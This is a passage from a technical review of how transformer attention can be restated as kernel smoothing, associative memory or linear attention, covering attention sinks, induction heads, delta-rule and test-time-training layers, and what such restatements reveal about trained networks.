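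In this model, margin maximisation had no visible effect on rank at the default setting, and weight decay caused the reduction at 1.0. The low-rank solution does not describe the query–key matrices from this ordinary pretraining run. This doesn't refute the theorems, because pretraining doesn't meet their conditions and training may approach their limits extremely slowly.

### Do heads select a single token?

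The other prediction appears to fit better, but the theorems don't explain why attention would concentrate on a token that carries almost no information. In Llama 3.1 405B, more than three quarters of the heads put at least 80 per cent of their attention on one such token. It could be "optimal" in the theorems' sense because attending to any other token would do more harm, but the theorems take the usefulness of each token as given.

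Softmax training doesn't force this concentration on the first token. Gated models learn softmax query–key weights from text just as ungated models do, yet most of the concentration disappears once the head has another way to switch off. Varre and colleagues suggested that sinks come partly from a drift towards low entropy during training, which may still help explain how a sink grows once it serves a function in the head. However, in the last layer of the 15-billion-parameter model, Qiu and colleagues found that the gate strengthened an existing tendency to attend to individual tokens.

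Gu and colleagues found that attention sinks became more common as weight decay rose to 0.5. Sinks appeared in 15 per cent of heads with no decay, 18 per cent at 0.1 and 41 per cent at 0.5. This is unexpected, because smaller weights should mean smaller scores and more even attention. Sinks became rare only at much higher settings, where the model predicted text noticeably worse.

Entropy is a common measure of how concentrated attention is. It equals $-\sum_j a_j\log a_j$, which is 0 when one token gets all the attention and $\log n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. Low entropy can be misleading in a model with sinks. If a head puts 83 per cent of its attention on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 100 others, its entropy is only 1.24, about the same as an even split among three or four tokens. But the part of its attention that affects the output is a plain average over 100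 tokens, which has an entropy of 4.61.

In the very small models of *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, average attention entropy on sequences of 96 tokens was 1.63 without a gate and 1.40 with one. Assuming natural logarithms, this is equivalent to splitting attention evenly among about five tokens without the gate and four with it. Entropy fell even though the sink shrank, which suggests that the rest of the attention became more concentrated. Attention was still some way from selecting a single token in both cases, and these results are weak evidence about large language models.

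A model with finite weights also cannot select a token exactly, and approximating exact selection becomes harder as the text gets longer. Petar Veličković and colleagues proved in 2024 that softmax attention over a whole text must eventually spread out as the text grows, because the model's scores have a limited range. A token whose score exceeds every other by 10 gets about 96 per cent of the attention in a text of a thousand tokens, but only about 2 per cent in a text of a million.

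### Induction heads

Induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, also appear in models trained on ordinary text. In the "Dr Okafor" example, such a head attends to "Okafor" when "Dr" appears again. Nelson Elhage and colleagues described these heads in small transformers without MLPs in 2021. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues found them in larger language models by checking which heads attend this way on repeated sequences of random tokens. The heads formed early in training, in the same short period when the models abruptly became better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence linking the heads to this improvement in small models without MLPs, but mostly correlational evidence in larger models with MLPs.

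Let $c_j$ be the part of token $j$'s vector that encodes the token itself and $p_j$ the part, written by a head in an earlier layer, that encodes its predecessor. The induction head forms its query from $c$ and its keys from $p$, so its output at token $t$ is

$$o_t=\sum_j\frac{\exp(\beta\,c_t\cdot p_j)}{\sum_l\exp(\beta\,c_t\cdot p_l)}\,v_j$$

where $\beta$ sets how selective it is. This is a kernel smoother on pairs of neighbouring tokens, with the first token of each pair as the input and the second as the output. If a match scores 8 and a hundred other tokens score 0, the match gets 97 per cent of the attention. If "Dr" appeared twice before, followed by different names, the two names share the attention equally.

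*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) suggests that attention is less mysterious once we see it as a smoother with a learned kernel. But the formula doesn't specify what the kernel has learned to compare, which is the important fact about an induction head. A head that attends to earlier copies of "Dr" itself has the same form, with $c_j$ in place of $p_j$, but copying from those positions would not produce "Okafor". The induction head matches "Dr" to "Okafor", although the words are not similar, because the key encodes the preceding token. Researchers learn this by tracing which earlier head wrote that information, or by disabling that head and checking whether the pattern disappears. The max-margin theorem of Gonon and colleagues for this kind of copying doesn't show what the key has learned to encode, because it freezes the layer that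 links each token to its predecessor.

The query–key matrix of an induction head must also be asymmetric. Making it symmetric would add the term $p_t\cdot c_j$ to the score, so the head would also attend to earlier copies of the word before "Dr". Matteo Saponati and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides develop more symmetric query–key matrices, while models trained to predict the next token develop directional ones.

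Inspection has also explained a simpler head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, which Barbero and colleagues describe as an if–else rule. The head responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the marker that opens the text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker the shortest, so the head makes a large change in the first case and almost none in the second. The kernel smoothing formula fits both cases, but the rule became clear only when researchers compared the attention pattern with the text and measured the value vectors.

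## Models built from the reformulations

Each restatement suggests ways to build a model. If attention works because it is a kernel smoother, other sensible kernels should do about as well as the exponential. If a linear attention layer works because it is a memory, a better rule for writing to it should improve recall. Engineers have trained many such models, mostly to save computation, and the results provide experimental evidence about the restatements that algebra alone can't.

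### Swapping the kernel

Tsai and colleagues trained transformers with four kernels on German–English translation and on predicting the text of Wikipedia articles. They also tried a symmetric version of each kernel, in which queries and keys share one matrix. They measured translation with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations (higher is better), and text prediction with perplexity (lower is better).

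| Kernel | BLEU, separate matrices | BLEU, shared matrix | Perplexity, separate matrices | Perplexity, shared matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $q\cdot k$ | Training failed | Training failed | Training failed | Training failed |
| Squared, $(q\cdot k)^2$ | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| Exponential | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Gaussian | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |

The Gaussian kernel gives almost the same results as the exponential kernel even though it lacks the key-length factor in softmax attention, so that factor was evidently unnecessary in these models.

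Tsai and colleagues attribute the linear kernel's failure to negative scores, which a smoother does not allow and which can make the scores sum to zero, as in the three-token example. Gu and colleagues' small models support this explanation, because they trained successfully with a plain dot product when the scores were not divided by their sum. The squared kernel avoids negative scores but gives a matching key and one pointing the opposite way the same score, so the three tokens get weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

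The language models with a shared matrix did well in this test even though induction heads need an asymmetric query–key matrix. This may be because the models also had Transformer-XL's separate position kernel, which is asymmetric, or because average perplexity can hide the loss of a particular skill.

In language modelling, how the model handled position mattered far more than the choice between exponential and Gaussian kernels. Multiplying a content kernel by a position kernel, instead of adding position vectors to content vectors, lowered perplexity from 30.97 to 24.10. The same change did not help translation, where BLEU fell from 33.98 to 33.62.

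### Kernels that reach zero

Softmax gives every token some weight. Statisticians also use compact kernels, which are exactly zero beyond a certain distance:

$$K(q,k_j)=\Big[1-\frac{\|q-k_j\|^2}{h^2}\Big]_+^{\,r}$$

The bracket with the plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero, $h$ is the bandwidth, and $r$ sets how smoothly the kernel falls to zero. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* proves that existing sparse replacements for softmax are smoothers with these kernels when queries and keys have length one. For $r=1$, the replacement is sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. It chooses the threshold so that the weights sum to one, which amounts to choosing a new bandwidth for each query.

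For the scores 1, 0 and −1, the threshold is 0 and the weights are 1, 0 and 0. The head returns exactly 10, where softmax returns 14.25. Doubling the temperature widens the kernel and changes the weights to 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

Since softmax attention spreads out as a text grows, a compact kernel should work better on sequences longer than those in training. The experiments tested this in Memory Mosaics, a transformer-like architecture in which each token's key also serves as its query. The models learned to recall values from sequences of length 64. On sequences 32 times as long, the $r=3$ kernel gave exact answers 61 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for a Gaussian kernel restricted to the 32 nearest keys. At 64 times the training length, the figures were 25 and 5 per cent.

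The advantage in ordinary language modelling was smaller. On simple children's stories, compact kernels lowered the loss in models with one or eight layers, but most kernels reached about the same loss with twelve layers. On a test of inferring artificial languages from examples, Memory Mosaics trained on 1,000 examples reached 93.9 per cent accuracy with a Gaussian kernel and 94.2 per cent with sparsemax, compared with 54.5 per cent for an ordinary transformer. The transformer's kernel is also close to Gaussian, so most of that gap must come from other parts of the architecture.

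### Better rules for writing to memory

The memory restatement has led to a longer series of models. DeltaNet replaced linear attention's additive write with the delta rule. In 2025, Songlin Yang and colleagues added a decay factor in Gated DeltaNet, and the Kimi team at Moonshot AI refined the decay in Kimi Linear's layer, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) separated erasing old content from writing new content.

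One pair of formulas covers all four:

$$\bar M_t=M_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t),\qquad M_t=\bar M_t+\big(w_t\odot v_t-\bar M_t(b_t\odot k_t)\big)k_t^\top$$

The first formula shrinks the old matrix column by column. The second subtracts what the matrix stores for the new key and writes the new value. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries, and the network computes $\alpha_t$, $b_t$ and $w_t$ from the current token.

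| Model | Decay $\alpha_t$ | Erase $b_t$ and write $w_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | None | One shared number |
| Gated DeltaNet | One number | One shared number |
| KDA | One number per key entry | One shared number |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | One number per key entry | Separate numbers for each key entry and each value entry |

Decay lets the model clear an old value without its key appearing again. In the two-pair example, the delta rule without decay ends with the matrix (4.92, 2.56). If the matrix is halved before the second write, it becomes (1.5, 0) and returns 0.9 for the second key, which is 4.1 below the target of 5. The update then changes the matrix to (3.96, 3.28), which still returns 5 for the second key.

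If interference is the main weakness of an additive memory, removing the delta rule's correction should hurt recall most when many associations compete. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested this at 1.3 billion parameters, using a control with the same number of parameters and memory size that added each new pair without the correction. Perplexity rose only from 15.90 to 16.28 without it. Accuracy at retrieving a long random identifier hidden in about 2,000 tokens of text fell from 89.8 to 72.1 per cent. When the model had to retrieve one of several pairs hidden in 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 37.8 to 30.9 per cent. These results fit the prediction, although average recall on real documents fell by less than one percentage point.

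### Scores against softmax

Two studies trained these models and a softmax transformer with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from the same collection of web pages. The second study is *Integral DeltaNet* (Oh, Yun and colleagues, 2026). The retrieval scores are average accuracies on six tasks that require finding information in a document.

| Model | Perplexity, Hatamizadeh and colleagues | Perplexity, Oh and colleagues | Retrieval, Hatamizadeh and colleagues | Retrieval, Oh and colleagues |
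|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax transformer | 19.22 | 15.90 | 38.1 | 45.6 |
| DeltaNet | Not tested | 15.73 | Not tested | 32.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 16.40 | 16.08 | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| KDA | 16.81 | 15.33 | 28.7 | 35.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 15.90 | 16.34 | 29.9 | 32.3 |

The best update rule differs between the two studies. Gated DeltaNet-2 performs better than KDA in the study that introduced it and worse in the other. The transformer's perplexity differs between the studies by more than three points, which is more than any gap between update rules. A claim that a delta-rule model predicts text better than a softmax transformer therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers trained the transformer.

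The retrieval gap is more consistent. Softmax attention scores 8 points higher than the best delta-rule model in one study and 10 points higher in the other. The gap mostly doesn't show up in perplexity, because few words in ordinary text depend on an exact detail from much earlier.

Oh and colleagues use a small example to show one limit of a matrix memory. Three keys of length one lie in a plane, and the first is the sum of the other two. For the first key, a matrix must return the sum of what it returns for the others. If both of those answers favour "yes", so does the first, even if its stored answer was "no". No choice of decay or write strength can fix this. They add a second matrix that averages past states of the first, and the query determines how much is read from each. This solves the example and raises KDA's retrieval score from 35.4 to 37.3, which is still well below softmax's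 score.

### Hybrids

Keeping some softmax layers recovers much more. In *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026), a model with three KDA layers for every softmax layer had a perplexity of 15.04, against 15.73 for KDA alone. Accuracy in extracting facts rose from 30.4 to 64.8 per cent on medical documents and from 49.6 to 64.8 per cent on web pages.

The update rule still matters in hybrids. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained hybrid models that differed only in their linear layers, each with 31.6 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active for any one token. The average score across tests of knowledge, code, mathematics and common sense was 62.7 with Gated DeltaNet-2, 61.3 with KDA and 60.1 with Mamba-2, which decays its memory but adds new pairs without correcting for what is already stored.

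Several recent language models use these layers. Siems and colleagues list Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.8-Next and OLMo Hybrid as users of Gated DeltaNet. Kimi K3 and Ling-3.0-flash use KDA, as do models from Upstage and Z.ai. The main appeal of these layers is that they use less memory and run faster. When Oh and colleagues ran eight texts of 64,000 tokens at once, the 1.3-billion-parameter transformer needed 83.7 GiB of memory and 42.6 milliseconds per token, while KDA needed 2.85 GiB and 3.3 milliseconds.

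### Exact solutions and deliberate overshooting

The delta rule takes one gradient step per token on a regression problem, whereas MesaNet, which Johannes von Oswald and colleagues presented in 2025, solves the whole least-squares problem at every token. An iterative solver adjusts the query to account for correlations between the keys, without computing a matrix inverse. In the two-pair example, with no penalty on large weights, the solver turns the query (1, 0) into (1, −0.75). Linear attention's matrix (6, 4) then returns 6 − 3 = 3, the stored value, instead of the 6 it returns for the original query. As the regression account would suggest, MesaNet predicted text better than earlier recurrent models at around a billion parameters, but needed more computation per token.

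Siems and colleagues found a use for the delta rule that the regression account does not explain. They allow write strengths of up to 2. With a key of length one, a strength of 2 turns an error of 3.2 into −3.2, so the fit does not improve. But the same update also acts on the matrix as a reflection, reversing the stored content along the key's direction. KDA's decay factors can supply a second reflection if they are allowed to be negative, and two reflections make a rotation.

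Rotations let a layer keep track of objects that change places, as in a shell game. Siems and colleagues trained one-layer models on sequences of up to 32 reorderings. The model with both extensions could still track three objects over much longer sequences, but was less reliable with four. KDA with only one extension, or neither, failed. One head in a successful model had learned a write strength close to 2.

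Their 1.3-billion-parameter language model also learned strengths above 1 in every layer, although its perplexity of 15.78 was no better than ordinary KDA's. The researchers don't know what the model uses these updates for. A rule derived from regression can evidently be useful for computations other than fitting keys to values.

### Gradient ascent in test-time training layers

In a test-time training layer, the memory is a small neural network instead of a matrix. As the layer reads the text, it updates this network's weights by gradient descent to bring the network's output for each key closer to the matching value. It then feeds the query into the network and outputs the result. Designers usually describe this as storing and retrieving key–value pairs, and have added better optimisers and deeper memory networks to make the storage more accurate.

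Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) challenge this description in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*. They tested the LaCT design in a language model with 760 million parameters and in a model that generates new views of a scene from photographs, and the ViTTT design in an image classifier. In one experiment, they reversed the inner training, so that every step made the fit to the values worse, and retrained each model from scratch. In another, they read the memory with the key instead of the query.

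| Version | Language model, perplexity | New views, image quality (dB, higher is better) | Image classification, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Neither change did much harm, and both slightly improved the language model. In a third experiment, the trained models ran with more inner steps per update. The inner loss fell as intended, but the language and view-generation models got worse.

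The loss function largely explains the ascent result. Both designs use the loss $-f(k)\cdot v$, where $f$ is the inner network. Increasing this loss for a value $v$ is the same as decreasing it for $-v$, so the model can compensate for ascent by learning value vectors with the opposite sign. If the inner network is a single matrix starting at zero, ascent stores $-\sum_i v_ik_i^\top$, which contains the same key-value pairs as descent with the sign flipped. The experiment therefore shows that lowering this particular loss isn't what makes the layer useful, but the layer may still be storing pairs.

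DeltaNet's squared error would be a harder test, but neither of the tested designs uses it. Gradient ascent on that loss multiplies the error on the current key-value pair by $1+\beta_t\|k_t\|^2$. With a key of length one and a step size of 1, the error doubles each time the pair appears, and flipping the signs of the values would not fix this.

The other two experiments are also compatible with a memory. Liu and colleagues expected that replacing queries with keys would badly damage standard attention. But the shared-matrix models of Tsai and colleagues did about as well as the originals, and Memory Mosaics use identical queries and keys by design. A token can use its own key to look up earlier tokens with similar keys, without a separate query. Liu and colleagues attribute the damage from extra steps to a mismatch with training, since the rest of the model had adapted to the original number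 of steps. The loss also has no minimum, so a lower value can mean a larger output instead of more accurate recall.

### Rewriting the inner network as linear attention

Liu and colleagues offer linear attention as a better description. Their proof requires an inner network whose last layer is a plain matrix, $f(x)=W\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ stands for all the layers before it. A gradient step on one token adds an outer product to $W$, whatever the loss. After $t$ tokens, the output is

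$$o_t=\Big(W_0+\sum_{i=1}^{t}g_i\,\phi_i(k_i)^\top\Big)\phi_{t+1}(q_t)$$

where $g_i$ is the step size times the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output. For the dot-product loss, $g_i$ is just the value times the step size. Momentum, which carries part of each gradient into later steps, only changes how strongly each pair counts.

This has the form of linear attention but can resemble it only loosely. The function $\phi$ changes as the inner network trains, so the features of the next query depend on every token before it. With a squared error, $g_i$ also depends on what the network has already stored, so DeltaNet is a kind of linear attention too. The formula holds for almost any network that has a linear last layer and learns by gradient descent. Linear attention is a memory matrix, so this description is consistent with calling the layer a memory.

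The version of the formula for LaCT also orthogonalises and adds in the wrong order. LaCT orthogonalises its updates, which makes them equally strong in every direction they cover. It does this to an accumulated sum, whereas Liu and colleagues orthogonalise each token's outer product and then add the results. The two orders can give different results. If two outer products are identical, orthogonalising their sum gives one normalised copy, while orthogonalising them separately and then adding gives two.

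Their ablation gives more direct evidence about which parts help. They removed features from the LaCT language model one after another until plain linear attention remained.

| Feature removed, in order | Perplexity | Speed of the layer (million tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.43 | 4.3 |
| Updates to all but the last inner layer | 15.93 | 10.6 |
| Weight normalisation | 16.31 | 30.2 |
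| Inner network (replaced by one matrix) | 16.23 | 49.7 |
| Learned step size for each token | 16.12 | 54.0 |
| Momentum | 15.97 | 57.3 |
| Orthogonalised updates | 16.80 | 124.6 |

Plain linear attention is 0.37 worse than the original and 0.87 worse than the best version. A single matrix with orthogonalised updates scores 15.97, almost as good as the best, so the deeper inner network added little to language modelling. The deeper network helped a little with generating new views, where replacing it with one matrix lowered image quality from 25.93 to 25.71 dB.

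Orthogonalisation made the largest difference to the language model, possibly because it stops the strongest shared directions among the keys from dominating each update. That would reduce interference much as least squares does. If so, accurate storage does matter, even though the inner loss measures it poorly. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They expect their results to extend to other designs, such as Titans and Atlas, but haven't tested those either.

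### Why good results say little about softmax transformers

A successful delta-rule model shows that training can make good use of a corrected memory matrix, but not that a softmax transformer keeps such a matrix. The retrieval gap suggests that the two kinds of model differ where exact recall matters, and hybrid designs are useful because of that difference.

Some of the success also comes from parts that aren't in the restatements. After multiplying each token by its query, key and value matrices, Gated DeltaNet-2 mixes the results with those of a few preceding tokens in a short convolution. The key for "Okafor" can therefore include information about "Dr", so one layer can find what followed "Dr" earlier in the text. A standard softmax transformer needs a head in an earlier layer to copy that information first. The two models could make the same prediction, with similar perplexity, through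 different internal steps.

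## Does a simpler form make a trained network easier to understand?

Besides suggesting new designs, the restatements might help people understand existing transformers. One of them helped Shalizi, who had been reading about neural networks and programming them since the early 1990s. He read the 2017 transformer paper several times and could follow the mathematics, but neither the paper nor several tutorials showed him what attention was supposed to do. It made sense to him only when a set of lecture notes led him to recognise it as kernel smoothing.

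Shalizi doesn't expect the comparison to help everyone, and he warns readers not to treat his notes as an authority. He also notes that a large and able group of researchers worked on kernel methods for years without producing anything like today's language models. Smoothing alone therefore can't explain why those models work so well, and the formula doesn't show what their learned kernels compare.

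His notes contain another exact restatement with the same weakness. A language model with a fixed maximum context is a finite-order Markov model, because its next-token probabilities depend only on the last $k$ tokens. So if a source produces 1s only in runs of even length, then once a run fills the whole context, the model can't tell whether the run's length so far is odd or even, although one bit of lasting memory would be enough. But earlier Markov models of text performed far worse, and the restatement doesn't explain why.

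Ilin and colleagues make the stronger claim that their density-estimating transformer is "not a black box", because attention can implement the classical smoothing method. That describes what the architecture can compute, but their trained network estimates densities more accurately than the classical method does, so it must be computing something else.

### Different matrices, identical predictions

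Even in a single head, the trained matrices are hard to interpret because many different matrices do the same job. Let $x$ be the token that supplies the query and $y$ a token that supplies a key. The score is

$$(W_Ky)\cdot(W_Qx)=y^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,x$$

If we multiply both matrices by the same rotation $O$, the score doesn't change, because $O^\top O$ is the identity matrix. Shalizi shows that the token vectors have even more freedom, since training adjusts them too. Write $W$ for $W_K^\top W_Q$. For any invertible matrix $R$, we can replace every token vector $x$ with $Rx$ and compensate in $W$:

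$$(Ry)^\top\,(R^{-\top}WR^{-1})\,(Rx)=y^\top Wx$$

For example, suppose the vector for "cat" is (1, 0), the vector for "dog" is (0.8, 0.6), and $W$ is the identity. The score between the two words is 0.8. If we multiply the second entry of every token vector by 10, so that "dog" becomes (0.8, 6), and divide the second diagonal entry of $W$ by 100, every score stays the same. But the cosine similarity between the two vectors falls from 0.8 to about 0.13, so someone inspecting the vectors would judge the words similar in the first model and nearly unrelated in the second.

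A whole transformer's predictions stay the same only if the other matrices that use the token vectors are changed to match, and normalisation steps limit which $R$ will work. Weight decay doesn't remove the ambiguity, because rotating a matrix leaves the sum of its squared entries unchanged.

The attention weights and the head's output are the same in every version. We can therefore describe which tokens a head treats as similar, but a single entry of $W_Q$ has no meaning by itself. Shalizi adds that this helps training, because there are many equally good solutions to find.

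### Why stacked smoothers are not a smoother

An average of averages is still an average, so two smoothers with fixed weights, one after the other, would amount to a single smoother. Transformer layers don't combine this way, partly because of the MLPs between them. Suppose two tokens have values $a$ and $b$, each either 0 or 1. A head gives them equal attention and returns their average $m$, and a small MLP then computes

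$$2\max(0,m)-4\max(0,\,m-\tfrac12)$$

The result is 1 if the values differ and 0 if they are equal. When both values are 1, any kernel smoother must return 1, but this network returns 0. Shalizi notes that a wide enough MLP with one hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function. Knowing that attention averages its values therefore reveals little about what the whole layer computes.

Above the first layer, the kernels also depend on more than the two tokens being compared. Each token's vector already contains information about other tokens, so the score between "bank" and "loan" depends on the words that came before each. Induction heads depend on this, because their keys encode the preceding token. We could instead define a kernel on whole passages, but computing it would require all the layers below, so the kernel would contain most of what we wanted to explain.

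### Domingos's kernel machine

Shalizi also sketches a language model as a smoother over its training data, which finds earlier contexts similar to the present one and averages what came next. One problem he lists is that a trained model doesn't keep its training data. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argues that in effect it does. A kernel machine compares a new input $x$ with stored training examples:

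$$y(x)=b+\sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i)$$

Unlike a kernel smoother, a kernel machine doesn't divide by the sum of the kernel values, and its coefficients $a_i$ can be negative. It sums over the training set, whereas an attention head sums over the tokens in the prompt.

The derivation assumes gradient descent with infinitely small steps. By the chain rule, the network's output for $x$ then changes at the rate

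$$\frac{dy(x)}{dt}=-\sum_i L_i'(t)\,K_t(x,x_i),\qquad K_t(x,x_i)=\nabla_w y(x)\cdot\nabla_w y(x_i)$$

Here $L_i'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output for example $i$. The tangent kernel $K_t$ is large when the same change in the weights would move both outputs the same way. Adding up the changes in output over training gives the final output as the initial output plus one contribution from each training example.

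For the model $y=wx$, trained from $w=0$ on the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the tangent kernel is the product of the two inputs. At the query 3, the first pair contributes 1.2 and the second 4.8, which add up to the correct answer of 6. In this linear case, the trained model is a true kernel machine.

In a deep network, the tangent kernel $K_t$ changes as the weights change. Domingos defines a path kernel, the total of $K_t$ over training, and sets the coefficient $a_i$ to minus the average of $L_i'$, weighted by $K_t(x,x_i)$. The coefficient therefore depends on the query $x$, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine it is the same for every query. For example, suppose $L_i'$ for one training example is −2 in the first half of training and −0.2 in the second. One query has a tangent kernel of 1 with this example in the first half and 0 in the second, and another query has the reverse. Their path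 kernels with the example are equal, but their coefficients are 2 and 0.2.

Domingos acknowledges this difference but still concludes that his result makes networks much easier to interpret, because it shows their weights as a superposition of training examples. He also doubts that deep learning discovers new representations, since he thinks gradient descent only selects among features that the architecture fixed in advance.

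Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) object in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* that the query-dependent coefficients leave no single kernel to analyse. They derive an exact version for classifiers trained with steps of ordinary size. If the network's output is a log-probability, the cross-entropy loss is minus the output for the correct class, so its derivative with respect to that output is always −1 and the coefficients stay constant. The network must also start with the same output for every input, so they initially set the last layer's weights to zero. But computing this kernel requires the weights from every training step and the gradients for every training example, so it does little to summarise the training run.

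The claim about representations is doubtful for a different reason. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend the formula to the average output of networks trained with random batches, momentum or Adam. They also note that a network behaves like a machine with one fixed kernel only in the limit of infinite width. Real networks do substantially better than fixed kernels. Their tangent kernels also change during training in ways that depend on the data, and a network whose features change in response to the data is learning those features.

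Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, tested how much the kernel helps explain a network in practice. In a network that separated a ring of points from a disc inside it, the kernel's nearest neighbours were much like the ordinary nearest neighbours, which made the network's predictions easy to follow. Another network received sequences of 64 positions, two of them marked, and had to decide whether the middle position lay between the marks. After training on 1,024 examples, it classified all 2,016 possible inputs correctly. Under the kernel, inputs were most similar when they shared exactly one mark. Beyond that, the researchers found it very hard to tell how the network separated the classes, even though a person can state the rule in one sentence.

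Courtois and colleagues also trained an image network to fill in outlines. Its answers overlapped the correct shapes by 99.8 per cent on test images, but by only 51 per cent on a more intricate shape. They take such failures as support for Domingos, who expects networks to do badly far from their training data. However, in a one-dimensional version of the task, a network with a suitable structure trained on sequences with 10 marks had an error of only $10^{-7}$ on sequences with 20. Widening the filter in one of its layers stopped training from converging. Domingos's theorem applies regardless of architecture, so it can't explain why one network extrapolates and another doesn't. Like the rank-one identity for prompts, it holds whatever the network has learned, even if the training labels were random.

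### Simplified stand-ins that fail on new data

An approximate restatement that matches a network on some inputs may not match it on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using strings of nested brackets. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on 200,000 strings, which had 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The transformers had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. The transformers learned to compute the nesting depth in the first layer and to attend to the latest unmatched bracket in the second. They were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75 per cent accurate on strings nested more deeply than in training.

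The researchers then simplified the second head and left the rest of the model unchanged. In one version, they kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most across a sample of training strings. With four directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100 per cent of the time on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original still got the answers right, but the simplified model often didn't. The main directions captured coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but not the finer distinctions that the original needed for unfamiliar strings.

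In another version, the head gave all its attention to the token with the highest score. This worked well on new arrangements, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper strings, so its results there overestimate the original's accuracy.

These two changes resemble the limit that the max-margin theorems predict for attention after long training, where the query–key matrix has low rank and all the attention is on one token. A head can therefore appear to have reached this limit on familiar data but still depend on what the limit leaves out.

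Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java functions. They simplified one head at a time, keeping 16 of its 64 dimensions. For words that had already appeared in the function, simplifying one head, which appears to be an induction head, lowered agreement with the original model to 75 per cent on Java and to as little as 61 per cent on languages absent from training. More deeply nested Java produced no visible gap, and fitting the simplification to more varied data might help in some cases. The models were small, but the experiment shows why agreement on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that a simplified model explains the original.

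An exact identity can't fail in this way, but the claims people add to it can, such as that a head's kernel has a fixed width or that a network runs least squares. Garg and colleagues' transformer, for example, stopped matching least squares on larger inputs.

### Architecture, training and the trained model

Philosophers of science have asked what makes a model understandable. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, starts from linear models, which most people consider easy to understand. Each coefficient measures the effect of one input, the effects add up, and the same change in an input always has the same effect. These properties hold even with ten thousand inputs, but a person may then not grasp how the model behaves overall.

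Räz draws on practical signs of understanding from earlier philosophy. People who understand a model can work out what would happen if an input changed, or roughly anticipate its behaviour without calculating. By this standard, the smoother view helps with a single head, because someone who knows it can see that a longer query makes the head more selective. But it doesn't let anyone anticipate the next word from GPT-3, which has 9,216 heads.

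He also distinguishes understanding how training produces a model from understanding the finished model. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024), he recommends stating both which part of machine learning we want to explain and which part we use to explain it. For transformers, it helps to separate three objects:

| Object | Typical question | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
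| Architecture | What can a head do with any weights? | Softmax attention can't return a number outside the range of its values |
| Training | Which weights does the optimiser tend to find? | Weight decay lowers the rank of query–key matrices |
| A particular trained model | What do these weights compute? | One head in Gemma 7B responds to a preceding apostrophe |

Many overstatements come from using evidence about one thing to draw conclusions about another. Ilin and colleagues judge how transparent their network is by what attention can implement. Domingos uses a formula about the path of training to draw conclusions about what the finished weights contain.

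Sullivan's concept of link uncertainty, from *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, helps describe the missing step. Her example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of counter sit on a checkerboard and a counter moves if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated. This shows how mild preferences could segregate a city, but finding out whether they did so in a real city requires evidence about that city. Link uncertainty is the lack of such evidence.

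Sullivan writes about using machine-learning models to understand the world, but the idea also applies if we treat the trained transformer as the thing to be understood and the restatement as the model of it. The hand-built gradient descent layer of von Oswald and colleagues then corresponds to the checkerboard, and trained networks to the city.

Sullivan also argues that an explanation of a system can often leave out how the system carries out its steps. A climate model that needs factorials gives the same forecast whichever of two standard procedures computes them. Similarly, a good account of a head can ignore which of the interchangeable query and key matrices training produced. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, object that explaining AI systems piece by piece doesn't show how they work as a whole, and they consider understanding the whole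 necessary for safety. The same objection applies to a restatement of one head until someone shows how that head works with the others.

### How to test an account of a trained model

A useful explanation of a trained model should predict results that were not used to develop it, preferably in cases where rival explanations predict something different. The bracket experiment is a good example to follow because its test strings differed from those used to fit the simplified heads.

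The explanation should also predict what happens when someone changes the network. For an induction head, disabling the earlier head that supplies its keys should stop the copying, while disabling an unrelated head should not. Retraining after the change makes the result harder to interpret because the model can compensate, as it could in the gradient-ascent experiment of Liu and colleagues.

The most demanding test of a simpler form is whether it correctly predicts where the network fails. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer that passed a test of this kind. On larger inputs, where a gradient step of fixed size overshoots, the layer still matched that step. Friedman and colleagues applied a similar test to a simplified head with eight directions. At depths seen in training, when the original model chose the wrong bracket, both versions tended to attend to brackets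 two levels too high or too low. At depths beyond ten their errors no longer matched, so the simplified head explained the original's mistakes only within the range of the training data.
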